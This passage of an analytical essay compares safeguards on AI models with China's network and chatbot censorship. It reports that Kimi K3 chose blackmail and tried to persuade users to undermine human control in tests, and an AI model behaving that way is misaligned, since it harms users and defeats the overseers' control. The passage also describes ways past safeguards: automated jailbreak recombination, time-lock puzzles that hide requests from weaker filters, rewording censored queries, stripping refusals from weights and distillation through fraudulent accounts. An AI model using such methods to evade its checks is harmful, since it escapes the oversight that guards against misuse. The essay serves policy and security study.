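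The research organisation FAR.AI had no such success with GPT-5.6 Sol. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated how much an attacker using this program would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field.

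| Hosted model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible, because FAR.AI simulated an attacker who puts in little effort, while the institute employs specialists. FAR.AI notes that expertise multiplied the number of jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The $14,000 is therefore the price of an automated search and may be far more than an expert would need to spend. If someone with the right skills charged $300 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would have cost $1,800, not much more than the $1,200 Vonk estimated for stripping GLM-5.3. However, few people have those skills, and the testers did not have to worry about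 losing their accounts.

A badly protected hosted model can be cheaper to break than an open one, as with Grok, which cost $58 to break. An attacker can also move from a strict service to a lax one, as users of The Pirate Bay moved to other piracy sites. Strong protection on one model is therefore most useful when that model can do something its rivals can't.

For the newest models, the companies' own results are encouraging. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the improvement came from training the model itself, so a host can also strengthen its service by improving the control in the weights. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. It gave that model a wider safety margin than Fable 5, but said the new model raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

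These safeguards now have to restrict more capable models. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testing the two models on a simulated company network where nobody had deliberately left a way in. Both models broke in. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone could gain by getting past those safeguards, not what the public can do with the models.

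### Three weeks in June

The best public record of a repair begins three days after Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that day.

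According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company examined the report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour, and it blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time. Government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

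The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When this happens, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

Shutting down the model had done far more collateral damage. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and they lost it for almost three weeks over a bypass that the company considered minor. It argued that recalling models for such narrow failures would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but its comparison with weaker models supports it, because turning off Fable 5 could do little to keep people from information they could still get from other services.

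Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it requires and how easily others can find it. One of their examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then could have been very serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because ordinary security scanners detect it.

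A company can also stop an old bypass from working on its next model. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and tried them on GPT-6 Astra. Both companies take reports from outside researchers, and OpenAI has a team that can respond at any hour.

But the company has to learn of a bypass before it can repair it. Someone who finds a new method and uses it rarely may escape notice for a long time, and a variation on a known method may get past a classifier trained on the original. The company also cannot take back answers that the model gave before the repair, which matters far more if an attacker needs only one good answer than if the attacker needs the model's help for months. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models.

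### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

A company that limits its service by country or identity has the same problem as the operators of the Great Firewall, because a proxy can hide where a user is. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there buy "airport" proxy subscriptions to reach it and other services. The proxy gets them past the government's filter and gives them a foreign address, which helps them get past OpenAI's regional limit.

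Identity checks face organised evasion too. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) cites Anthropic's public accusation that Chinese AI companies were using answers from its Claude models to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The accusation involved some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges.

Classifiers that look for weapons or malicious software are little use against distillation, since most of the questions can be ordinary. The company has to notice that the accounts are connected. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach without doing anything suspicious. Blocking one account would have removed very little of the operation, and whoever ran it could open another, much as the operator of an "airport" proxy service replaces a blocked server.

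Stricter checks would make false accounts more expensive, but they would also put off honest customers and exclude people without the right documents. Such checks are easier to apply to the few organisations given access to a model like Mythos 5 than to the millions of people who use an ordinary chatbot.

Distillation can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has bypassed. A company can use another model's answers to help train its own, then publish the weights without the original's outer controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale before releasing Kimi K3. Moonshot did not respond to questions about the allegation. If the allegation is true, some of the ability that Anthropic kept behind classifiers and account checks may now be in a model that anyone can download.

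### Requests a smaller filter cannot read

In 2025 Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and co-authors published a mathematical argument that some harmful requests will get past any filter that has less computing power than the model it guards. Companies normally use these weaker filters because a filter as powerful as the model would make every answer much more expensive.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which scramble a message so that opening it takes a set amount of calculation, even with many computers. Suppose a filter can spend one second on each prompt and the model can spend a minute. An attacker could put a forbidden request inside a puzzle that takes ten seconds to open. The model has time to open it and answer, but the filter must allow or block the prompt before it can read the request.

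Ball and co-authors show how to hide such puzzles in prompts that no fast filter can tell apart from harmless ones. A filter that refused every prompt that might contain a puzzle would therefore have to refuse the harmless ones too. They prove a similar result, in a more specific setting, for filters that check the model's answers.

The argument assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that the filter is outside the model and has fewer resources than the model. It proves that some models can be attacked this way, not that every chatbot would solve such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside. The result therefore rules out a filter of this kind that works perfectly for every model, but a company can't use it to estimate how many real attacks its filter will miss.

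A simpler version of the problem occurs in practice. UK AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its monitor does not. The attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers also relied on the model to combine pieces that the filters had seen only separately.

Probes avoid part of this difficulty because they read the protected model's own activity. If the model has worked out a hidden request, that activity may contain some trace of it, even though the filter could not have found the request in the text. Ball and co-authors' result covers filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly apply to probes, but it doesn't show that they are safe either. Cunningham and colleagues' probe missed some known attacks.

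### Kimi K3 with and without its host

Agarwal compared Kimi K3 with and without its developer's filter by testing it on two hosting services. Moonshot, the developer, ran the model with the filter on, and a company called Together ran the official weights without a filter. The model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together's, so the filter was not the only difference.

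| Test | Moonshot, with filter and reasoning | Together, with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The refusal figures are the clearest evidence about the filter. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests that something stopped them before the model could reply. It also returned nothing for 93 per cent of the questions in a biology test. On these tests, Moonshot's filter caught most of the harmful prompts that the model would have answered, but only by blocking a very large share of the harmless ones. Anthropic's figure of 0.05 per cent isn't comparable because it comes from ordinary traffic, whereas test designers often choose harmless prompts that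 sound dangerous.

The results for blackmail and persuasion are harder to interpret. Reasoning may have led the model to behave better, or the filter may have removed its worst answers, and the audit can't separate the two. Agarwal treats the results from Moonshot's service as the least misbehaviour one should expect from the model. A business that read only those results and then ran the weights itself could see much more misbehaviour than it expected.

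Like someone who downloads an open model, a person who stole a closed model's weights would be free of the company's deployment-layer controls and could probably remove the refusals just as easily.

Companies therefore have to guard the weights as carefully as the service. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stronger encryption and protection for the weights of its most capable models, along with isolated test environments and tighter limits on access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so someone who stole the weights of the public version would also get the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organisations.

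## What does Chinese political censorship of AI models show about each layer?

The controls compared so far mostly had different aims. A firewall that blocks foreign news and a classifier that blocks help with weapons have different users, who want different things. China's political censorship allows a closer comparison, because similar content rules apply at the firewall, in the chatbots that Chinese companies host and, in some cases, in weights that anyone can download.

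### The duty on providers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Their services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image, among other things. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it), and report to the authorities.

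If a foreign service breaks these rules, the internet regulator must ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it. This gives officials a legal basis for blocking foreign chatbots at the firewall, although some companies, such as OpenAI, don't offer theirs in China anyway.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and divides the work between layers.

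| Layer | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Training data | Reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the rest |
| Weights | At least 90% of the model's raw answers to test questions must be acceptable |
| Hosted service | Check what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend persistent offenders |
| User's device | If the company installs a model there, add a module that checks answers and updates its word list online |

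The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's answers before any filter acts on them. If a service got a million such questions a day and relied on training alone, a model that only just passed could give 100,000 unacceptable answers a day. The standard also recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. A company can add the name of a new scandal to a list much faster than it can retrain and test a model.

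Companies can't just have their models refuse every political question. In the standard's suggested tests, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions but no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones, which include questions about China's history and political system. The editors of the English translation question how far the government can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing to release new models quickly.

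### Five chatbots and 80 questions

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured what five hosted chatbots blocked in March 2025, before the standard took effect (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and put all 240 queries to each service five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the services to see text that a server had sent but the web page did not show.

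| Service | English queries blocked | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The counts cover queries that a service blocked at least once. They leave out refusals that the model itself wrote, so Doubao may have been stricter than its total suggests. The companies were all subject to the same law, so the large differences between them suggest that each had considerable freedom in applying it.

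All five services could block a question before the model answered it. Four of them each blocked the same queries in all five runs. Baidu-Chat blocked only one query at this stage, but often stopped after planning a web search.

Blocking the answer was much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a query in at least one of five runs, but it did so in all five runs in only 29 of those cases. The filter may still have been working as intended, because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something that triggers the filter. DeepSeek often blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer named Xi Jinping. A user who asks again may therefore get an answer. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 queries at least once, but it blocked only 504 of the 1,200 attempts.

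Output filters also acted late. The services sent answers a few words at a time, so part or all of a forbidden answer had already reached the user's computer by the time the filter acted. Interrupted answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones. A company could prevent this by checking the whole answer before sending any of it, but users would have to wait longer.

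Three services could also block a query after searching the web and sending the user links to the results. The sites that the five services linked to most included seven that the firewall blocks in mainland China, among them Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. A chatbot could therefore link to a page that the firewall blocks.

Ablove and colleagues reworded every question that the input or output filters had blocked, and eventually got an answer to each one. WeChat users get past the word lists on its server in a similar way. Ablove's team did not run its tests from mainland China, but the blocking followed much the same pattern from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

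### Why the companies use filters as well as training

A company could in principle do all its censorship through training. Ablove and colleagues point out that this might suit the government better, because a model can give a misleading answer in the same tone as any other, whereas an error message shows the user that something is forbidden.

They argue that training is too unreliable for a company with a strict legal duty. Training data is so large that nobody can remove every objectionable passage, and even a model trained on perfectly filtered data could invent something forbidden in reply to an innocent question. People can also use prompts to get around a model's trained refusals. Chinese authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to shut down in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements.

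The tests gave this argument some support. When a model wrote its own refusal, it did so in only about three of the five runs on average. When asked why Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen called it a normal rotation of officials in one run and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. These examples are anecdotal, and the researchers inferred the companies' reasons from the law and the services' behaviour without asking the companies.

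Censorship by the host can also interfere with ordinary business. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes tests of models from Chinese providers on questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Only 18 refusals remained in almost 24,000 attempts, so the interference was small overall, though it might still matter to a bank analysing Moutai. Moonshot's own service refused another 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all of them through an intermediary called NanoGPT. This suggests that Moonshot's filter caused the refusals and that the weights contained no such limit.

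### DeepSeek R1 on a private computer

Some political censorship remains after someone downloads a model's weights, unlike censorship applied by an outside filter. DeepSeek's R1, an open model published in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On many Chinese political subjects, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply, even when run on a private computer with no outside filter.

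In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety training. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model. They then discarded any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe and kept those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts. Removing the unsafe questions mattered because an OpenAI model had also refused about 83 per cent of the questions in an earlier collection, many of which asked for help with something harmful.

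Only 2.7 per cent of R1's censored answers were outright refusals. The rest recited a favourable official position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, the model replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A test that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of this censorship.

The researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. For a fairer measure, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, but only two thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a famine.

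R1's censorship depended heavily on how someone asked. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they gave it sensitive articles to summarise or translate. They also got full answers to about 98 per cent of the original prompts without changing the weights.

R1 had not lost its knowledge of these subjects. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 to comment on 646 topics through DeepSeek's hosted service. In 72 cases, its visible reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer used none of the topic's words. For another 12 topics, the service returned an error message or an empty reply. Because the researchers used the hosted service, they could not be sure how much of the suppression came from the weights.

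Other Chinese models have similar political limits. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese censors treat social media similarly, often tolerating criticism but removing posts that could bring people together.

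The difference between settings also appeared in open-weight models, although the experiments could not distinguish limits trained into the models from filters added by a host. The strictest models were not the hardest to get around. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of durability, because it measures how often a model refuses when nobody is trying to defeat the control.

### What a smaller copy inherits

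DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples from R1. These models learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding but almost none of its censorship. Each gave a censored answer less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

A few examples can still be enough to pass censorship on to another model. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The new model then censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other political subjects, and the model began to answer some unrelated science questions without reasoning first. DeepSeek's smaller models probably didn't pick up R1's censorship because their training data contained very few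 political examples, whether or not anyone intended that.

A limit trained into one model can therefore disappear when a developer uses that model's answers to train another. Someone who wanted R1's mathematical ability without its political censorship could download one of DeepSeek's smaller models.

Alibaba seems to have relied mainly on its hosted service for censorship. When Naseh and colleagues ran its open model QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but they found it much stricter on Alibaba's website. Testing only the website would therefore have greatly overstated the censorship in the weights.

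### R1 1776

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and published the result as *R1 1776*. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 subjects censored in China, and Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts related to them. It then fine-tuned the model on answers to such prompts.

eWeek gives an example of the difference. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to the island. The retrained model discussed the possibility of Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

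Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and reported that it did as well as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers. Retraining had removed the censorship thoroughly, without obvious damage to the abilities that made R1 popular.

The retraining may have made the model less accurate. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and compared the retrained model's answers with those they had drawn from the original R1. One AI judge found the original more accurate 58 per cent of the time and another 62.5 per cent. In one answer, the retrained model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges can make mistakes, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. Even so, a model that has stopped refusing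 can still give wrong answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* adds that the company did not disclose exactly where its replacement answers came from.

Naseh and colleagues considered retraining R1, which has 671 billion parameters, too expensive for a university team, but anyone can download Perplexity's retrained version. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how other groups have removed R1's censorship by editing or compressing the weights. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial part of what R1 had learned, but that other people could still edit much of it out.

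### Can open models carry information past the firewall?

Someone in China with a copy of R1 1776 can ask it about the Tiananmen crackdown without sending anything through the firewall. Some models published by Chinese companies would do almost as well, judging by how rarely QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's smaller models refused. Such a model is much like a large encyclopedia that answers questions, and the user can pass it to a friend on a memory stick.

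Some people can get the hardware to run these models. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of R1 or R1 1776 need about 336 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The weights of QwQ-32B need about 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. The smallest models run on almost any computer, but they store less knowledge and make more mistakes.

A model is a poor substitute for a proxy in other ways. It has no information newer than its training data, so it can't provide news of a protest that began yesterday, and a reader with no other sources can't easily check its answers about an earlier one. Access also doesn't guarantee interest, since most of the Beijing students who got a free circumvention tool in Chen and Yang's experiment did not use it to read foreign news.

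However, people may come across political information in a model they downloaded for something else, much as some Chinese Instagram users did through the VPNs they installed in 2014. Someone who runs an open model to write computer code could also ask it an idle question about 1989. None of the studies described here measured how many people in China use models in this way, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

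The government's best response may be to filter on the device. The national standard requires companies that install models on users' devices to include a filter with a regularly updated word list, much like the one in TOM-Skype. This could reach the many people who use whatever model comes with their phone, but it would have little effect on anyone who downloads the bare weights and runs them with other software.

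Censorship in a model's weights can also affect people outside China. Liu and colleagues note that earlier information controls applied within a country's borders, whereas a limit in the weights can apply wherever people use the model. A company in Brazil or Kenya that builds a product on R1 may pass on the Chinese government's account of Taiwan to customers who don't know which model they are using. No Chinese official has to contact the company for this to happen. The company can retrain the model or choose another, but first it has to notice the problem, and R1's usual stock answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

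### From political limits to safety limits

Political censorship differs from safety training in several ways that affect durability, so R1 1776 does not prove that every limit in open weights is equally easy to remove.

Many respectable people want political censorship removed from AI models, so Perplexity could remove it openly, advertise the result and expect its customers to approve. A company that taught a model to design dangerous viruses could expect disapproval. The contrast is weaker for safety refusals in general, since hobbyists and security companies openly publish models without them.

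DeepSeek also had little reason to make the censorship survive outside China. The 2023 measures cover services for the mainland public and don't mention copies of a model that other people have altered. Political limits can also deter foreign customers, so a Chinese company might benefit when someone else removes those limits. A developer worried about bioterrorism, by contrast, would care about altered copies in any country.

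These models may also reflect a lack of effort in training more than the limits of what training can achieve. If 30 examples were enough to make a small model censor most questions about Taiwan, Alibaba could presumably have made QwQ-32B much stricter. None of the developers is known to have protected its model's political limits against tampering. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary training than about tamper-resistance methods such as TAR, which have their own record of failure.

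The largest difference is that the forbidden political facts are already public outside China. Encyclopedias, newspapers and memoirs describe the Tiananmen crackdown, so a developer would struggle to filter every account of it out of training data drawn from around the world. Even if a developer succeeded, anyone abroad could collect the missing material from a library, retrain the model on it and check the model's answers against it. Someone trying to restore filtered knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious would probably find it much harder to collect the material and to check the answers.

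## Does the history of network filtering predict what happens to controls in weights?

Perplexity retrained R1 once, and anyone can now download the result for free, whereas a proxy user in China has to pay every month. The firewall's history is a good guide to open weights only if such differences don't change the outcome. Two simple models help test this, one of what a bypass costs each user and one of how long a control stays broken.

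### A monthly fee and a shared bill

Someone who gets past a network filter pays a set-up cost, s, and then a fee, m, for each of T months:

cost per user = s + m × T

With open weights, somebody pays a single sum, F, to remove the safeguard, and N people use the result. If running the model costs each of them h a month, then:

cost per user = F ÷ N + h × T

If F is $500, which lies between the cost of stripping Llama 2 in 2023 and Vonk's estimate for GLM-5.3, each of 10,000 users has a share of five cents. A Chinese proxy at $2.80 a month costs $33.60 a year, or $38.60 if setting it up takes $5 worth of the user's time. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, getting past the firewall costs each user over 700 times as much as a share of F.

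The difference comes entirely from sharing. A person who strips a model and gives it to nobody pays the whole $500, about 13 times the cost of a year's proxy service. If 13 people use the stripped model, the cost per person is about the same as the proxy service. With 10,000 users, F would have to reach $386,000 for the two to be equal.

F is sometimes zero. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

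Proxies also rely on work that benefits all their users, such as writing Shadowsocks. But each customer uses bandwidth too, and the operator has to keep replacing servers that the censor blocks, so part of the monthly fee covers those replacements. By contrast, once a model's safeguards have been removed, keeping them off takes no further work.

### When hardware costs dominate

Running a large model can cost far more than removing its safeguards. The table's figures are for a person who uses a model for ten hours a month and rents processors at $3 an hour each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it needs two servers with eight processors each.

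| What the user does | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Subscribes to a proxy | $38.60 |
| Runs a small stripped model on a computer they already own | $0.05 plus electricity |
| Pays $20 a month for a service that hosts stripped models | $240 |
| Rents two processors for a stripped GLM-5.3 | $720.05 |
| Rents 16 processors for a stripped Kimi K3.1 Pro | $5,760.05 |

A user spends more on hardware than on removing the safeguard once h × T exceeds F ÷ N, which happens almost at once for large models. The two processors needed to run GLM-5.3 cost ten cents a minute, so after 30 seconds a user has spent as much on hardware as on their share of removing the safeguard. Even a much smaller group of 84 people would together spend more than $500 on hardware if each ran the model for an hour.

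Difficult tasks raise the running cost further. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 needed about $1,000 of computing to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. Building two such attacks would cost more than removing the model's safeguards.

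These costs support an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. According to a summary, *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he objects that critics of open models assume that downloading the weights is enough, when a user also needs computing power and tools.

The cost of hardware is a poor safeguard, though, because it is the same for harmful and harmless use. A company that already runs GLM-5.3 pays nothing extra for hardware if an employee switches to a copy stripped of its safeguards. Users can also share the cost of a machine. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, someone who sent a million tokens a month and got back 200,000 would pay $4, not much more than for a proxy. A company that hosted a stripped copy for many customers might charge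 a similar price.

The hardware needed to run a capable model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. A user who waits may therefore not need to rent a server.

Falling prices also affect F. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on safeguards against biological misuse, assumes that the cost of the computing needed for a given result falls 1.4-fold a year if only hardware improves, or 4.2-fold if training methods keep improving too. For a safeguard to still cost more than $10,000 to remove after three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to remove at the start on the slower assumption, or about $740,000 on the faster one. The essay estimates that undoing the best data filtering costs about $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

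The cost of training a similar model from scratch also sets an upper limit, because no attacker would pay more than that to remove a safeguard. The essay estimates that training Evo 2, the genetic model, cost about $10 million. That cost would fall below $100,000 in about four years on the faster assumption and in more than a decade on the slower one.

### Five days open, ten days closed

The second model concerns repair. Suppose that a bypass works for L days before the operator repairs the control, and that people then need S days to find another. The control is open for L days in every cycle of L + S days:

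share of time open = L ÷ (L + S)

If L is 5 days and S is 10 days, the control is open for a third of the time, or about 122 days a year. The share rises to 83 per cent if the repair takes 50 days, and to 97 per cent if it takes a year. As L grows without limit, the share approaches 100 per cent, however large S is.

Published weights are the extreme case because the developer cannot recall them to make a repair, so the safeguard protects them only until the first bypass. If somebody removes the safeguard after 10 days, a working bypass exists for 97 per cent of the first year. A defence that held for 100 days would reduce this to 73 per cent, but the share would be 86 per cent over two years.

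A control that can't be repaired can still succeed if nobody bypasses it until the product has lost its value, as nearly happened with the Xbox One. A safeguard in an AI model might need to last for much less time, because newer models soon replace older ones, but most of the safeguards tested so far have failed within hours or days of computing.

Being able to repair a control doesn't help much if nobody does it. The Great Firewall began blocking fully encrypted proxies in November 2021. A workaround arrived 68 days later and still worked in February 2023. People who used it could get past the block for at least 85 per cent of the time between those dates, although the firewall's operators could have changed their rules at any point.

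The formula also assumes that everybody relies on the same bypass. A user with three independent bypasses, each working a third of the time, would have at least one available 70 per cent of the time. This is why some airport customers pay for more than one service.

The share of time a control is open is a poor measure of how well it stops an attacker who needs only one answer. A control that is closed two thirds of the time may only delay that attacker, who can wait ten days for the next bypass.

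### Where the two contests differ

The models leave out several differences that affect how easily a bypass succeeds. A hosted model resembles the firewall in some ways and open weights in others, so the table includes all three.

| | Network filter | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves last? | Both sides keep taking turns | The host can respond while it runs the service | Anyone who has a copy |
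| Who can observe failed attempts? | The operator, to some extent | The host | Only the person trying |
| What harmless use shields a bypass? | Similar-looking traffic | Similar-looking requests | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Can someone separate the control from what it guards? | Yes, by taking another route | Only someone with access to the weights | Usually for refusals, not for missing knowledge |

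Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't change the controls in copies that others have downloaded. Z.ai used its two-week delay to strengthen GLM-5.3's controls. Baptista and Chen report that these included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloaded the weights got the effects of the training, but not necessarily the screening and monitoring systems.

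Attackers can also use later inventions against an old safeguard. Removing a safeguard used to require some engineering skill, but *Tamper resistance is a moving target* points out that AI agents are getting better at this kind of engineering. The safeguards in a model published in 2026 therefore have to withstand whatever agents can do in 2028. The firewall's operators also face new methods, but they can change the filter in response.

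A host can act on failed attempts to get past its model's safeguards. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has only about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. With a private copy of the weights, the same attacker can keep trying until something works. An attacker who can easily open new accounts can also keep trying for longer, so the host's identity checks matter even if its classifiers are good.

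The firewall is somewhere in between. Its operators can detect suspicious connections, but they often can't identify the user or tell a proxy from an unusual business program. In *Two kinds of censorship resistance*, nullchinchilla, a pseudonymous writer on circumvention, distinguishes between censoring particular uses of a service and blocking the whole service. Encryption makes it difficult to censor particular uses, so a censor may block the whole service unless the collateral damage would be too great. Chinese dissidents have used GitHub, a website for sharing computer code, as a forum because the country's programmers depended on it.

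Harmless use protects people who tamper with weights in much the same way, because a defence such as SpecDef also hinders ordinary fine-tuning. These people are in a stronger position than the dissidents, however. GitHub could remove the dissidents' forum, just as Google and Amazon stopped supporting domain fronting, but nobody can withdraw the ability to fine-tune a model on a private computer. People who want to share a model widely after removing its safeguards still depend on companies such as Hugging Face.

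Green Dam was easy to separate from what it guarded, and a model's refusals often are too. The comparison with network filters fails when the model lacks the knowledge. A proxy can reach a blocked page because the page still exists on another computer, but bypassing a control cannot recover a fact that a model never learned. For data filtering, the difficulty of finding text that teaches the missing facts may therefore matter more than anything in the firewall's history.

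### The lead of closed models

All this seems to favour hosted controls, but they restrict access to a dangerous ability only until an open model has it too. After that, an attacker can use the open model instead.

Open models match the ability of closed models after a short delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, a closed model had first reached its score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

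The gap was longer for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry from October 2026, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. But the American evaluators at CAISI (2026) found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in cyber ability. The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

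The gap before an equally capable open model appears limits how much a hosted control can achieve. Suppose attackers can get past the control a third of the time, and such an open model, without a lasting safeguard, appears after six months. Over two years, attackers would have the ability for two months through the hosted model and 18 months through the open one, or 83 per cent of the time. A perfect hosted control would reduce that only to 75 per cent.

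With a three-month gap, the imperfect control would leave the ability available for 92 per cent of the two years. Lengthening the gap from three months to six would therefore help as much as perfecting the control when the gap is six months. Hosted controls may also affect the length of the gap, since a company that fails to stop distillation may help its open competitors catch up.

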